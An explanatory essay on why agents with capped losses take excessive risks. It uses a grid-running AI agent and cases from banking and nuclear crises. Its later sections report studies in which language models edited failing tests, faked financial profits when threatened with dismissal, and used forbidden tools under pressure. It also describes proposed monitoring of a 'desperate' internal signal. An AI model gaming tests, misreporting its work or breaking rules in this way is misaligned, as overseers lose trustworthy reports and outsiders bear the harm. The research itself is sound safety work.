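With a budget of 10, the assistant counts both bad outcomes as −10. The moderate answer is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, and the extreme answer is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. If this is its last reply, it gives the extreme answer, although the moderate one is better for the user. With these numbers, it would do the same for any budget below 50.

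Limited liability doesn't always make the agent reckless. If the assistant has a small budget but many replies left, it asks for more detail, because losing the user would also lose all the later points. With a large enough budget, it gives the moderate answer. It becomes reckless when it has a small budget and few replies left, which is one reason agents close to failure may take more risk.

A larger penalty doesn't help, because an assistant with a budget of 10 would still count a very dissatisfied user as −10 even if the penalty were a million points. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a designer can instead raise the reward for safe outcomes, provided that some safe action never leads to the same outcomes as the dangerous one. In the example, adding more than 8 points to the neutral outcome makes asking for more detail the best choice. This protects the user from the worst outcome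 but still doesn't give them the moderate answer.

Rewarding the grid agent when the lights stay on would achieve little, because they nearly always stay on whether or not it runs the test. If the reward is instead for each record of a completed test, the agent can earn it only by running the test. With a budget of $500 million, a reward of more than $15,000 per record is enough to make testing worthwhile for the agent, but it would also give the agent a reason to run unnecessary tests.

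Jarne Ornia and colleagues' other remedy is to make the agent plan further ahead, so that it has more future reward to lose. How much further it must plan is inversely proportional to the difference in survival chances between the safe and the risky action. That difference is 5 percentage points for the assistant but only 1 in 100,000 for the grid agent. For the remedy to work, the grid agent would need about $2 billion in future reward to lose, or 100,000 future decisions worth $20,000 each. Planning further ahead is therefore a poor defense against very rare disasters, though it can discourage frequent ones.

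The researchers also gave a puzzle to five language models available in early 2025. The player starts with $1 and chooses between two coins each round. The silver coin always pays $1, while the gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, and the game ends if the player runs out of money. In a three-round game, starting with gold gives an expected final balance of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for silver, because a player with $1 can lose only $1.

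Three reasoning models chose gold when told to think for as long as they needed, and silver when told to think briefly. Two models without extended reasoning chose silver. The researchers had told the models to maximize expected returns, so gold was the right answer. In a ten-round game, where silver is the better start, all five chose silver. The researchers don't claim statistical significance. The result suggests that better reasoning helps a model notice that its losses are limited, but it doesn't suggest that the model would exploit such a limit at other people's expense.

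*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes placing AI agents inside companies called A-corps, whose resources the agents need to reach their goals and so have a reason to protect. But the proposal has the same weakness as the utility's liability. An agent that cares only about losing its A-corp's $500 million will accept up to a 40-in-a-million chance of a blackout to save $20,000.

### Whose attitude to risk the agent should have

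An operator also has to decide how cautious an agent should be when it acts for someone else. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two main approaches. A "proxy agent" copies its user's attitude to risk, as a personal assistant might. With an "off-the-shelf tool", the developer chooses the attitude, although users may be able to pick from a menu.

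They model the menu on a set of retirement portfolios. In one broker's illustration, $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 grew to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio, whose largest loss was 14%, and $892,000 in an aggressive one, whose largest loss was 44%. A user can understand that choice without knowing decision theory. Developers can also combine the approaches, for example by letting an agent copy its user only within fixed limits.

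The case for copying is that most people are not risk-neutral. In experiments that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse. Some people also object to the risk itself. If a financial adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's savings and wins, the client may still feel wronged. But a client who insists on the safest choice for every investment will probably retire with much less money, and an agent that copies this preference may not serve the client well.

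Lara Buchak, whose decision theory gives extra weight to bad outcomes, says an agent should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk when it doesn't know the user's. For example, a carpool driver needs the passengers' permission to drive with broken seatbelts, but not to fix them and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that too much caution also harms people, by depriving them of gains they would have wanted to pursue.

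Neither approach protects outsiders. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that goes 30 mph over the speed limit because its user is very averse to being late. The car matches the user's caution about lateness but endangers everyone else. Similarly, an agent that perfectly copied the utility's attitude would skip the test, because the utility can't lose more than $500 million. This is a strong reason for limits that users can't change, which Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest for agents that could expose others to unreasonable risk.

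In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma argues that the right attitude to risk depends on whether the agent acts for an individual user or for a designer or regulator responsible for many agents. Suppose a rescue center can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Someone facing this choice once might reasonably save the one. A designer whose system will face it 1,000 times can expect to save about 1,500 people by taking the chance each time, compared with 1,000 by always choosing the certain rescue. Thoma concludes that designers should make agents risk-neutral in individual choices.

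The designer's view also makes rare disasters harder to dismiss, because agents at many utilities can skip far more tests than one manager could. But Thoma's argument relies on good and bad results averaging out. If every copy of an agent installs the same faulty update, many grids could fail at the same time, and the developer would have reason to be more cautious than a risk-neutral agent.

### Who answers for the result

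Thoma also points out a difficulty with sharing responsibility between designers and users. A choice that makes sense across thousands of cases may be one an individual user couldn't justify, and blaming the user for it seems unfair. Clatterbuck and colleagues still favor sharing responsibility, because an agent's behavior usually depends on both the people who design it and the people who supervise it.

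They distinguish recklessness from negligence, which means being unaware of a risk one should have known about. A developer that never measures how often its agent skips safety tests would be negligent, while one that measures this, finds a serious danger and sells the agent anyway would be reckless.

A company can leave someone else to answer for a risk it created. In March 2018, for example, one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed a pedestrian while a test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supervising it. The car detected something in the road 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification, and it alerted Vasquez only 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that Vasquez believed was on. According to US crash investigators, that system would probably have prevented the collision.

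The investigators named Vasquez's distraction by a phone as the probable cause, though Vasquez claimed to have been watching a work channel as instructed. They also criticized Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to a lesser crime.

Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that developers of AI agents may try to avoid liability by asking users to approve plans at the last second. If a utility employee has to approve fifty software changes a day, the approvals are little evidence that anyone has checked the risk. But they could still shift the blame from the developer to the employee, which would give the developer less reason to make the agent safer.

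### Making the decision-maker pay

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell shows that negligence can give a company with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does.

Suppose the $20,000 test only halves the chance of a blackout, from 20 in a million to 10 in a million. Under strict liability, running it lowers the $500 million utility's expected payment from $10,000 to $5,000. Under negligence, if the law requires the test, running it removes the whole $10,000. The utility skips the test under both rules, but a company worth $1.5 billion would run it only under negligence.

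The negligence rule has two weaknesses, however. A court has to know which precautions the company should have taken, which is difficult if an AI agent finds a shortcut that nobody had considered. And a company that takes the required precautions doesn't pay for the remaining risk, so it may run a business whose dangers outweigh its benefits. The European Union has chosen strict liability for defective products, and a 2024 directive extends it to software, including AI. The directive makes more companies liable, although it can't make a bankrupt company pay. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put it into national law.

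The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages as a way to charge companies for disasters too large for them to pay for or insure. A court would add the charge when a smaller accident revealed the same kind of risk. Suppose each skipped test also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a local outage that does $1 million of damage. The part of the blackout risk that the utility doesn't bear is worth $95,000 per skipped test. Spread over the local outages, this comes to

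$95,000 / 0.001 = $95 million per outage

The utility can afford that, and running the test is now much cheaper than skipping it.

This works only if small accidents give warning of large ones and courts can estimate the chance of a disaster that hasn't happened. A company might also prevent the local outages without making a regional blackout any less likely. In the United States, the Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages more than nine times the actual damages will rarely be constitutional, and in this example they would be 95 times the actual damages.

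The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear reactor operators to buy private insurance, and after a large accident they all contribute to a common fund. The total available was about $16 billion in 2024, and the law caps the industry's liability at that amount.

A fund like this helps victims more than it encourages care. If 100 utilities shared the cost of every $10 billion blackout equally, each would pay $100 million. Skipping the test would then save the utility money as long as the chance of causing a blackout was below 200 in a million, five times its limit without the fund. Because each member pays for the others' mistakes, the members would have a reason to inspect one another, but the fund makes the utility safer only if those inspections are effective.

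### Insurance and the market in late 2026

Companies with limited assets have little reason to buy full insurance voluntarily. A fair premium for the blackout risk from one skipped test would be $100,000, but $95,000 of that would cover losses the utility would never have to pay itself. Governments can make insurance compulsory, and *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows when this helps.

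Suppose a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, that person's expected liability is $1,000. With $500,000 of compulsory cover, the fair premium is $5,000. If the insurer can see how careful the person is, lowering the chance of harm by a tenth of a percentage point reduces the premium by $500, whereas an uninsured person's expected liability would fall by only $100. If the insurer can't see how careful the person is, insurance can make people less careful, because they no longer bear the loss and being careful doesn't lower their premium.

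An insurer could ask to see the grid agent's test records and charge more for every skipped test. It would need to know which tests matter, but not how the agent reasons. Many insurers, however, are uncomfortable covering AI because they can't trace how a system reached its result, according to beSpacific's *Insurance carriers quietly back away from covering AI outputs*. The insurers AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley asked US regulators in 2025 for permission to exclude AI liabilities. LaPorte (2026) reports in *Who’s left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* that by July 2026, insurers in all 50 states had approval to remove AI from standard liability policies.

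Reports differ on how often insurers use these exclusions. *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (Jeziorski, 2026) describes them as spreading rapidly when companies renew their policies. But sources quoted in Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI* don't often see them in the United States, where market conditions make insurers reluctant to offer less cover. One underwriter said the American wording deals with chatbots and generative AI but not effectively with agents. A utility may therefore not know whether its policy covers a blackout caused by its agent until it makes a claim.

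Exclusions don't necessarily make companies less careful. A company worth $5 billion that can't insure against a blackout has a strong reason to run the test. The danger comes from companies with much less to lose, which have less reason to be careful and whose victims would go without compensation.

Some insurers now sell separate AI policies, with limits of $2 million to $50 million, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Even the largest would cover only 0.5% of the losses from the blackout. An insurer with $50 million at stake would charge a fair premium of $500 for a skipped test, far too little to outweigh the $20,000 saved by skipping it. A law requiring $10 billion of cover would fit the risk better, but it would amount to a ban if nobody sold such a policy.

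Governments could also require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets before running a grid this way. In the example, a minimum of just over $2 billion would make testing worthwhile. Shavell likewise finds that the best minimum is below the full harm, because a higher one excludes too many companies whose work is worth its risks. But if regulators can inspect the test records, they can require the test instead.

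Where no rule applies, safety still depends on an agent whose own goals take the full $10 billion loss into account. But such an agent would cost the utility $15,000 each time it ran the test, so the utility would have a financial reason to buy a less careful one.

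## Recognizing agents that gamble because they are failing

A scoring rule can cap an agent's losses just as bankruptcy caps a company's. Suppose an agent needs 100 points to pass and is sure of 90. It can gamble instead, with a 30% chance of reaching 100, a 69% chance of staying at 90 and a 1% chance of a disaster that leaves it at minus 100,000. The expected value of the gamble is

0.30 × 100 + 0.69 × 90 + 0.01 × (−100,000) = −907.9

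or about minus 908 points. But if the score records only a pass or a fail, 90 points and the disaster both count as zero. The gamble is then worth 30% of a pass and the safe option is worth nothing, so the agent gambles. It would do the same if the disaster cost 100 million points.

Economists call this gambling for resurrection: taking a bad bet because it is the only way left to avoid failure. The agent hasn't misjudged the odds, and making it more risk-averse wouldn't help, because any chance of passing is better than none. An agent that is already sure to pass with 105 points has nothing to gain from a gamble, so it will refuse even a tiny risk of falling below 100. The same agent can therefore look extremely careful in an easy test and reckless in a hard one.

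### How the accepted risk rises

An agent that is behind usually still has some chance of passing safely. Call that chance s, and suppose a shortcut guarantees a pass unless it causes a disaster, which happens with probability p. If passing is worth V to the agent and its harm weight for the disaster is L, it takes the shortcut when

(1 − p) × V − p × L > s × V

so the highest risk it will accept is

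p* = (1 − s) × V / (V + L)

This is the ordinary break-even probability multiplied by the chance of failing. Under pass/fail scoring, L is zero and p* is 1 − s. The table compares a pass/fail agent with a grid agent that gains $2 million by meeting a deadline and counts a blackout as a loss of $10 billion.

| Chance of passing safely | Risk accepted under pass/fail scoring | Risk accepted by the grid agent |
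|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.2 in a million |
| 99% | 1% | 2 in a million |
| 90% | 10% | 20 in a million |
| 50% | 50% | 100 in a million |
| 0% | Anything short of certainty | 200 in a million |

Both agents accept more risk as they get closer to failing, and for the grid agent this can be reasonable. If meeting the deadline really is worth $2 million, removing a 10% chance of missing it is worth $200,000, twice the expected loss from skipping the test.

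If the blackout becomes ten times as harmful, the grid agent's limits fall to about a tenth of those in the table, while the pass/fail agent's limits stay the same. Evaluators can therefore tell the two apart by varying the size of the harm. They should do this while the agent is behind schedule, because a test with plenty of time covers only the top rows of the table.

### Savings and loans

The best-known human case is the collapse of American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in the 1980s. Thrifts took short-term deposits and made long-term mortgages at fixed rates. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, they had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned, and many became insolvent without being formally declared so. Regulators lacked the money to pay off the depositors, so they let insolvent thrifts stay open, and Congress allowed thrifts to make riskier loans.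 Federal insurance protected the depositors, so they had little reason to withdraw their money.

If the owner of an insolvent thrift kept a safe portfolio, the business would slowly fail. A speculative property loan might rescue it, and if the loan went bad, the insurance fund would bear the loss. Between 1986 and 1995, about a third of all thrifts (1,043) failed. Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation estimated the cost at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion.

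George Akerlof and Paul Romer gave a rival explanation in their 1993 paper *Looting*. They argued that many owners were taking money out of their thrifts rather than trying to save them. An owner could have the thrift lend a developer the full cost of a project plus several years of interest. The interest was then paid out of the loan itself, so the loan could not go into default during those years. The thrift reported high profits, and the owner took them out as dividends before the project failed.

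Akerlof and Romer pointed out that a gambler wants the bet to succeed. Someone hoping to rescue a thrift would check that borrowers were real and their property was worth something, yet many thrifts barely kept records of their loans. Gambling and looting need different remedies. A safe way to survive may stop a gambler, but it won't stop a looter, whose plan never depended on the thrift's survival. Both motives were probably at work, so the $153 billion doesn't measure the damage from gambling for resurrection alone.

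### Barings and losing wars

Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore for the British bank Barings, is closer to the pure case. From 1992, he hid trading losses in account 88888 while reporting profits to London. The losses were about £2 million at the end of 1992, £23 million a year later and £208 million at the end of 1994. After an earthquake struck Kobe in January 1995 and Japanese shares fell, he bought huge numbers of contracts that would pay off if the market recovered. The market fell further, and by the end of February the losses had reached £827 million, more than the bank's entire capital.

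If Leeson had been discovered at the end of 1994, he would already have lost his job and probably gone to prison. Losing another £600 million of the bank's money would have added little to that punishment, while a lucky recovery might have erased the evidence. The timing fits gambling for resurrection well, though it doesn't show whether Leeson calculated this or couldn't bear to accept the loss.

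Leaders who are losing a war can face a similar choice. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, analyze a head of state who knows more about a foreign intervention than the public does. If the public removes leaders who fail, it discourages reckless interventions, but it also gives a leader who is already losing a reason to fight on. Making peace now would mean certain removal, while a longer war offers a chance of victory, with most of the harm falling on soldiers and civilians.

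In *War and Punishment* (2000), the political scientist Hein Goemans applied this reasoning to Germany in the First World War. He argued that leaders of partly repressive governments could expect severe punishment after either a modest or a disastrous defeat, so they had little reason to settle for a modest one. In early 1917, Germany resumed sinking merchant ships without warning, although its leaders knew this would probably bring the United States into the war. But the navy had forecast that Britain would seek peace within about five months. A leader who believed that forecast might have taken the same risk without fearing punishment, so this case is weaker evidence than Barings.

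*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested the effect directly on people. Paired players raced for a bonus and chose between safe and unsafe actions. A winner who had always acted unsafely had a 60% chance of losing everything. Players who fell behind acted less safely, and the rules gave them a reason to, because a player who was going to lose anyway did not face that risk.

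### Distressed banks that take less risk

Failing institutions don't always gamble. In *How Important is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?*, Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2020) studied American banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, which each included a financial crisis. On average, distressed banks borrowed less relative to their capital and reduced observable measures of risk.

The researchers list several reasons a failing bank might not gamble. Its license to operate is valuable, so its owners may still have something to lose. Regulators restrict what troubled banks can do. Managers' incentives may also differ from the shareholders'.

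This is strong evidence against assuming that a typical troubled bank will gamble. It is weaker evidence about the worst cases, because average risk-taking can fall while a few banks take enormous risks, and observable measures would have missed an account like Leeson's. At both the thrifts and Barings, someone in trouble could still place large bets and nobody stepped in. An AI agent that works unsupervised and has to reach a pass mark may be in the same position.

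### Language models at a losing slot machine

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six language models $100 each to play a simulated slot machine. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so players lost 10% of their stake on average, and the best choice was to stop at once. In one version every bet was $10, and in the other the model could choose any stake from $5 to $100. Each model played 1,600 games of each version, under 32 combinations of instructions.

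Every model went bankrupt more often when it chose the size of its bets. Bankruptcy rates ranged from 0% to 3.1% with fixed bets and from about 5% to 72% with variable bets. After a single loss, the share of their money that models bet rose by an average of 58% with variable bets. It rose by 10% with fixed $10 bets, only because the models had less money left.

Being allowed to bet more explains only part of this. In a follow-up, Lee and colleagues gave a single small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, additional freedoms one at a time.

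| Rule for the stake | Share of games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Always $70 | 2% |
| Model picks once, up to $70, and keeps it | 5% |
| Model picks again every round, up to $70 | 85% |
| Model picks again every round, up to its whole balance | 80% |

Bankruptcies rose sharply only when the model could choose a new stake after a loss. With a fixed stake, the model usually stopped after its first loss.

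A second game offered a safe exit and three losing investments. The riskiest and the safest investment had the same expected loss. Telling models to set their own profit goal raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. Setting a goal also led them to pick the riskiest investment more often. Telling them to maximize their reward made almost no difference to the bankruptcy rate.

A self-set goal works like a pass mark and can make large bets sensible even in a losing game. Suppose a slot machine player cares only about turning $100 into $200. Betting $10 at a time gives about a 26% chance of success, because the player makes many bets and loses an average of 10% of each. The chance rises to about 45% if the player always bets just enough to reach $200 with one win, or everything they have if they can't bet that much. A player with this goal should make large bets and stop at $200.

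When the models could choose how much to bet, several made many moderate losing bets. When told to set a goal, the models raised their target during play in nearly half of the games. This looks more like chasing losses than calculated gambling for resurrection. This behavior is also harder to correct by changing the score, because the models were already losing under the existing one. Explicitly instructing them to maximize expected value did narrow the gap between fixed and variable betting for the models that showed one. All six models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

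Newer models sometimes become more careful when they are losing. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play poker and cut one player's chips from 1,000 to 500 or 100. Most models then entered fewer hands. GPT-5.4 kept entering nearly as many but raised less often when it had only 100 chips, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. The researchers found no uniform "last-stand" response, so having few resources isn't enough to make these models gamble. But the instructions set no target or deadline, so a player with 100 chips wasn't certain to fail. The experiment therefore didn't test what the models would do if only a big win could save them.

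### Agents that can't succeed honestly

Other experiments make honest success impossible. In Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues' *PropensityBench* (2025), an agent has a safe tool and a forbidden one for the same job. The safe tool always returns an error, and the instructions spell out the harm the forbidden tool would do. The agent then receives up to twelve increasingly urgent messages about matters such as deadlines, money or its own replacement. Across twelve models, agents used the forbidden tool in an average of 18.6% of cases before any pressure and 46.9% by the end.

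This comparison exaggerates the effect of pressure, because the second figure counts any use of the forbidden tool over 13 rounds. If the agent gives up, it simply receives the next message. GPT-4o, for example, went from 4.7% to 46.1%. A model with a constant 4.7% chance per round would reach

1 − (1 − 0.047)^13 = 46.5%

without any response to the growing pressure. Gemini 2.0 Flash is more convincing. It went from 3.7% to 77.8%, and a constant chance would have produced only 39%. To measure the effect properly, researchers would need a control group that received twelve neutral reminders.

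In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four models prepare a company's annual financial reports and warned them that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal. The company made a profit for two years and then lost money for three. No model faked a report in a profitable year. In the three loss-making years, the models reported false profits in 7, 10 and then 14 of 20 runs, and often overwrote the original data. The rise fits the idea that agents take more risk as failure nears. It could also have happened because a model that had faked one report needed to fake the next to stay consistent.

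The newest test is better designed. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave models 20 short programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the models that the team would accept the work when all the tests passed, so scoring was pass/fail and there was no honest way to pass. Some runs added a history of repeated failure and criticism, and others added a threat of shutdown.

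Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs and reported the contradiction in 238 of them. Three other models often cheated, either by editing the test or by writing code to satisfy it. Together, they cheated in 68% of runs without pressure, 86% after repeated failure and 67% under the threat of shutdown. The effect of repeated failure comes from an exploratory analysis. The planned test combined both kinds of pressure, and its result was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The pass mark seems to have mattered more than the pressure, since the three models cheated in about two-thirds of runs even without pressure.

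Models' answers about shortcuts were a poor guide to their behavior. GPT-5.6 never chose a shortcut in 200 hypothetical dilemmas, but it cheated in 86% of its programming runs.

Failing agents may also show an internal warning sign. Anthropic (2026) studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotion concepts internally. The Decoder reports that a pattern associated with "desperate" grew stronger as the model failed at an impossible programming task. When researchers artificially strengthened this pattern, the model cheated more, and it cheated less when they strengthened "calm". Developers could monitor such a pattern during long tasks, whether or not the model feels anything.

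These experiments mostly measure cheating, which differs from accepting a small risk of disaster. An agent that rewrites its code to satisfy a faulty test is certain to break the specification, and the harm is minor. It is more like the thrift owners who looted than the ones who gambled. The experiments are good evidence that an unreachable pass mark can lead some models to break a rule they have read, but they don't show how large a risk of catastrophe those models would accept to avoid failing.

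### Giving partial credit

Awarding points for incomplete work gives a failing agent something to lose, which lowers the risk it will accept, but it may still gamble. In the opening example, suppose the agent receives the points it actually earns, but a disaster still counts as zero. The safe option is then worth 90 points and the gamble 92.1, so the agent still gambles.

Keeping the 30% chance of reaching 100 and varying the chance of disaster gives these limits:

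| Scoring | Highest chance of disaster accepted |
|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 70%, all of the remaining probability |
| Actual points, with disaster counted as zero | 3.3% |
| Actual points, with disaster counted as minus 100,000 | 0.003% |

A designer needs to give partial credit, which makes the limit about 20 times stricter, and to count the disaster in full, which makes it about 1,000 times stricter still.

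The evidence for partial credit is mostly indirect. In a 2004 experiment by Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma, people solved word puzzles and reported their own scores. Those with a specific target exaggerated more often than those told to do their best, especially when they had narrowly missed the target. The lower bankruptcy rate of models without a profit goal also supports partial credit, but neither experiment compared it with pass/fail scoring for an AI agent that could cause a disaster.

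### Rewarding an honest report of failure

A designer can also give the agent credit for stopping and explaining why it can't finish. If a pass is worth 1 point and an honest report is worth r, an agent with a 30% chance of passing by gambling will report instead whenever r is above 0.3. If r is too high, though, the agent will give up on tasks it could have finished. With r at 0.5, it would abandon a task it had a 40% chance of completing safely. Awarding the full r points only after someone confirms that the task was impossible would reduce this problem.

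The most direct support for this remedy comes from experiments in *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which changed the tests in established programming benchmarks so that they contradicted the instructions. When agents could stop and flag the task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The option also slightly reduced performance on the original, solvable tasks.

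Ozer and Nti went further and told agents that the specification took priority over the tests and that reporting a conflict was "an acceptable outcome". None of seven models cheated in 280 runs, although five of them had cheated in 88% of the matching runs without this instruction. The instruction made both points at once, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. Neither study explicitly rewarded agents for reporting.

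A general appeal to do good work is much weaker. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, and agents exploited them more than half the time. A prompt stressing valid results lowered the rate by only 6 percentage points. The successful instructions told agents what to do when the goal and the rules conflicted, so the designer has to foresee the conflict. A grid operator could write, "If you can't finish the tests by the deadline, leave the old software running and report the delay."

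### Stepping in earlier

The third remedy is to take the decision away from the agent before failure becomes certain. A 1991 law requires American regulators to restrict a bank in stages as its capital shrinks, and generally to take control of it while some capital remains. The law's record is mixed. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2011 that it had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund after the 2008 crisis, partly because a bank's capital falls only after the bank is in trouble. Ben-David and colleagues found that distressed banks reduced risk both in 1985–1994, when the law was absent or new, and in 2005–2014, so the law can't be the only reason for their caution.

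For AI agents, the clearest hint comes from the slot machine experiment, where LLaMA went bankrupt 5% of the time when it couldn't change its stake after a loss and 85% of the time when it could. Zhong and colleagues found a smaller effect in programming, where allowing several attempts with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. The extra attempts also raised honest success on solvable tasks from 80% to 83%, so stopping every agent after its first failure would prevent some honest successes.

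After two or three failures, an operator could remove the agent's power to take irreversible steps but let it keep trying. The grid agent could continue to look for the fault while a person decided whether to install the software. The operator should act on early signs, such as failed attempts or time running short, because by the time the agent reports that it can't succeed safely, it may already have taken the gamble.

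## Judging risks created on purpose, as in nuclear brinkmanship

In brinkmanship, one side deliberately creates a shared risk of disaster to make its opponent give way. A safer method would defeat the purpose, because a smaller risk is a weaker threat. This differs from the case of a failing agent that takes a dangerous shortcut, since that agent would still rather succeed without the danger.

Nuclear-armed states use brinkmanship because they can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war deliberately. If two states can each destroy the other even after being attacked, starting a nuclear war would be suicidal, so neither expects the other to do it over a disputed island or city.

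In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1960) proposed threatening a chance of war rather than war itself. His simplest example is two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe the threat. But if the first person starts rocking the boat, it may tip over whether or not anyone wants it to, so the other has a good reason to start rowing.

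Schelling described what he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". His ideal device for making one is a box with a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if it lands on certain numbers. Its owner sets it going and shows the opponent that only compliance will stop it. Blockades, military alerts and small wars also create a risk of a larger war, through an accident or a moment of panic, but they do so less precisely.

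Threatening a risk of war is also safer for the state making the threat than threatening certain war. If the opponent can't or won't back down, a state that threatened certain war must either start one or lose its credibility. A state that threatened a 1-in-20 chance of war can carry out its threat and still have a 19-in-20 chance of avoiding war. Avoiding war doesn't show that the risk was small, though, any more than surviving one round of Russian roulette does.

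### The highest risk a side will run

Suppose that winning a crisis is worth W to one side, conceding costs it C, and disaster costs it D. Suppose also that the opponent is sure to yield, but only after the two sides have run a risk r of disaster. Holding on is worth (1 − r) × W − r × D, while conceding at once is worth −C. The side holds on if

(1 − r) × W − r × D ≥ −C

so the highest risk it will run is

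r* = (W + C) / (W + D)

Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, calls this figure the side's resolve. If W and C are both 10 and D is 1,000, resolve is 20 / 1,010, or about 2%. This is the ordinary break-even probability, with W + C as the gain from holding on and D − C as the extra loss if disaster occurs.

The formula gives an advantage to the side that cares less about disaster. Suppose two AI agents run neighboring grids during a power shortage. One of them has to cut off some customers, at a cost of $1 million, and until one does, the risk of a $10 billion blackout across both grids keeps rising. If winning saves only the $1 million, an agent that counts the blackout in full will accept a risk of up to 1 in 10,000. An agent with the mistaken $1 billion harm weight will accept up to 1 in 1,000, so it can outlast its neighbor.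 Its owner would then have a commercial reason not to correct the mistake.

If both sides knew each other's resolve, there would be no crisis. The less resolute side would know it was going to lose, so it would concede before running any risk. Powell argues that crises happen when each side thinks it may be the more resolute. The sides then bid up the risk, as if in an auction, until one drops out or disaster strikes. Both run the risk, including the side that eventually concedes.

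Uncertainty about the opponent lowers the risk worth running. Suppose a side is deciding whether to hold on for one more day and will concede tomorrow if the opponent doesn't yield today. If the opponent yields with probability q, the highest risk of disaster it should accept for that day is

q × (W + C) / [(D − C) + q × (W + C)]

With the same values of 10, 10 and 1,000, the limits are:

| Chance that the opponent yields today | Highest risk worth running today |
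|---|---|
| Certain | 2.0% |
| 50% | 1.0% |
| 25% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.2% |

In one of Powell's examples, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less. A side whose resolve is 10% then runs a risk of only about 1.5%. Powell points out that the theory predicts leaders' reluctance to take risks, which critics sometimes cite as evidence against it.

A side can still run more risk in total than it would have accepted at the start. Suppose it would accept a 2% risk of catastrophe for certain victory. If each day carries a 1% risk and the opponent always seems to have an even chance of yielding that day, holding on is always just worthwhile, yet after three days the total risk is about 3%. The opponent's persistence should make the side less hopeful that it will yield, but the risk the side has already survived is not a reason to stop.

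### Thirteen days in October 1962

The best-known case is the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962, American spy planes photographed launch sites in Cuba for Soviet missiles that could reach Washington. President John F. Kennedy's advisers considered an air strike, but on October 22 he announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. The blockade was unlikely to start a nuclear war at once, but any encounter at sea could lead to one.

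*We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) describes how little each leader knew about the other's plans. Kennedy knew that some of the missiles were probably ready to fire, and by October 26 he knew that the Soviets also had short-range nuclear rockets in Cuba. He didn't know that by October 25 the Soviet leadership was willing to withdraw the missiles if he promised not to invade. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, saw the US Navy enforcing the blockade gently and an American columnist suggesting a trade. He seems to have concluded he could get more, and also asked Kennedy to remove American missiles from Turkey. Meanwhile, the Americans were preparing an air strike for the following Monday or Tuesday.

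Some of the worst dangers came from people whom neither leader fully controlled. A Soviet submarine near the blockade carried a nuclear torpedo that the Americans didn't know about. In one recent account, American planes dropped flares near it to take photographs, and its captain, thinking he was under attack, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo for firing. Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, saw an American ship signal an apology, and the captain then canceled the order. Arkhipov would have missed the signal if a colleague with a searchlight hadn't got stuck in the conning tower and delayed him.

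On October 27, a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba because a local commander read his orders more broadly than Moscow intended. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace during the crisis. The American general Curtis LeMay sent nuclear bombers past their usual turnaround points without telling Kennedy.

The crisis ended on October 28, when Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In exchange, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately offered to withdraw American missiles from Turkey within a few months.

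### What odds did Kennedy accept?

When the blockade began, Kennedy reportedly thought the chance of war was 20%. Others say he later put it at "between one out of three and even". Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior analyst in one of the working groups, estimated between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, because he and his superiors thought American nuclear superiority would force Khrushchev to back down. Ellsberg later learned how far the leaders had been losing control and decided that the higher estimates were right.

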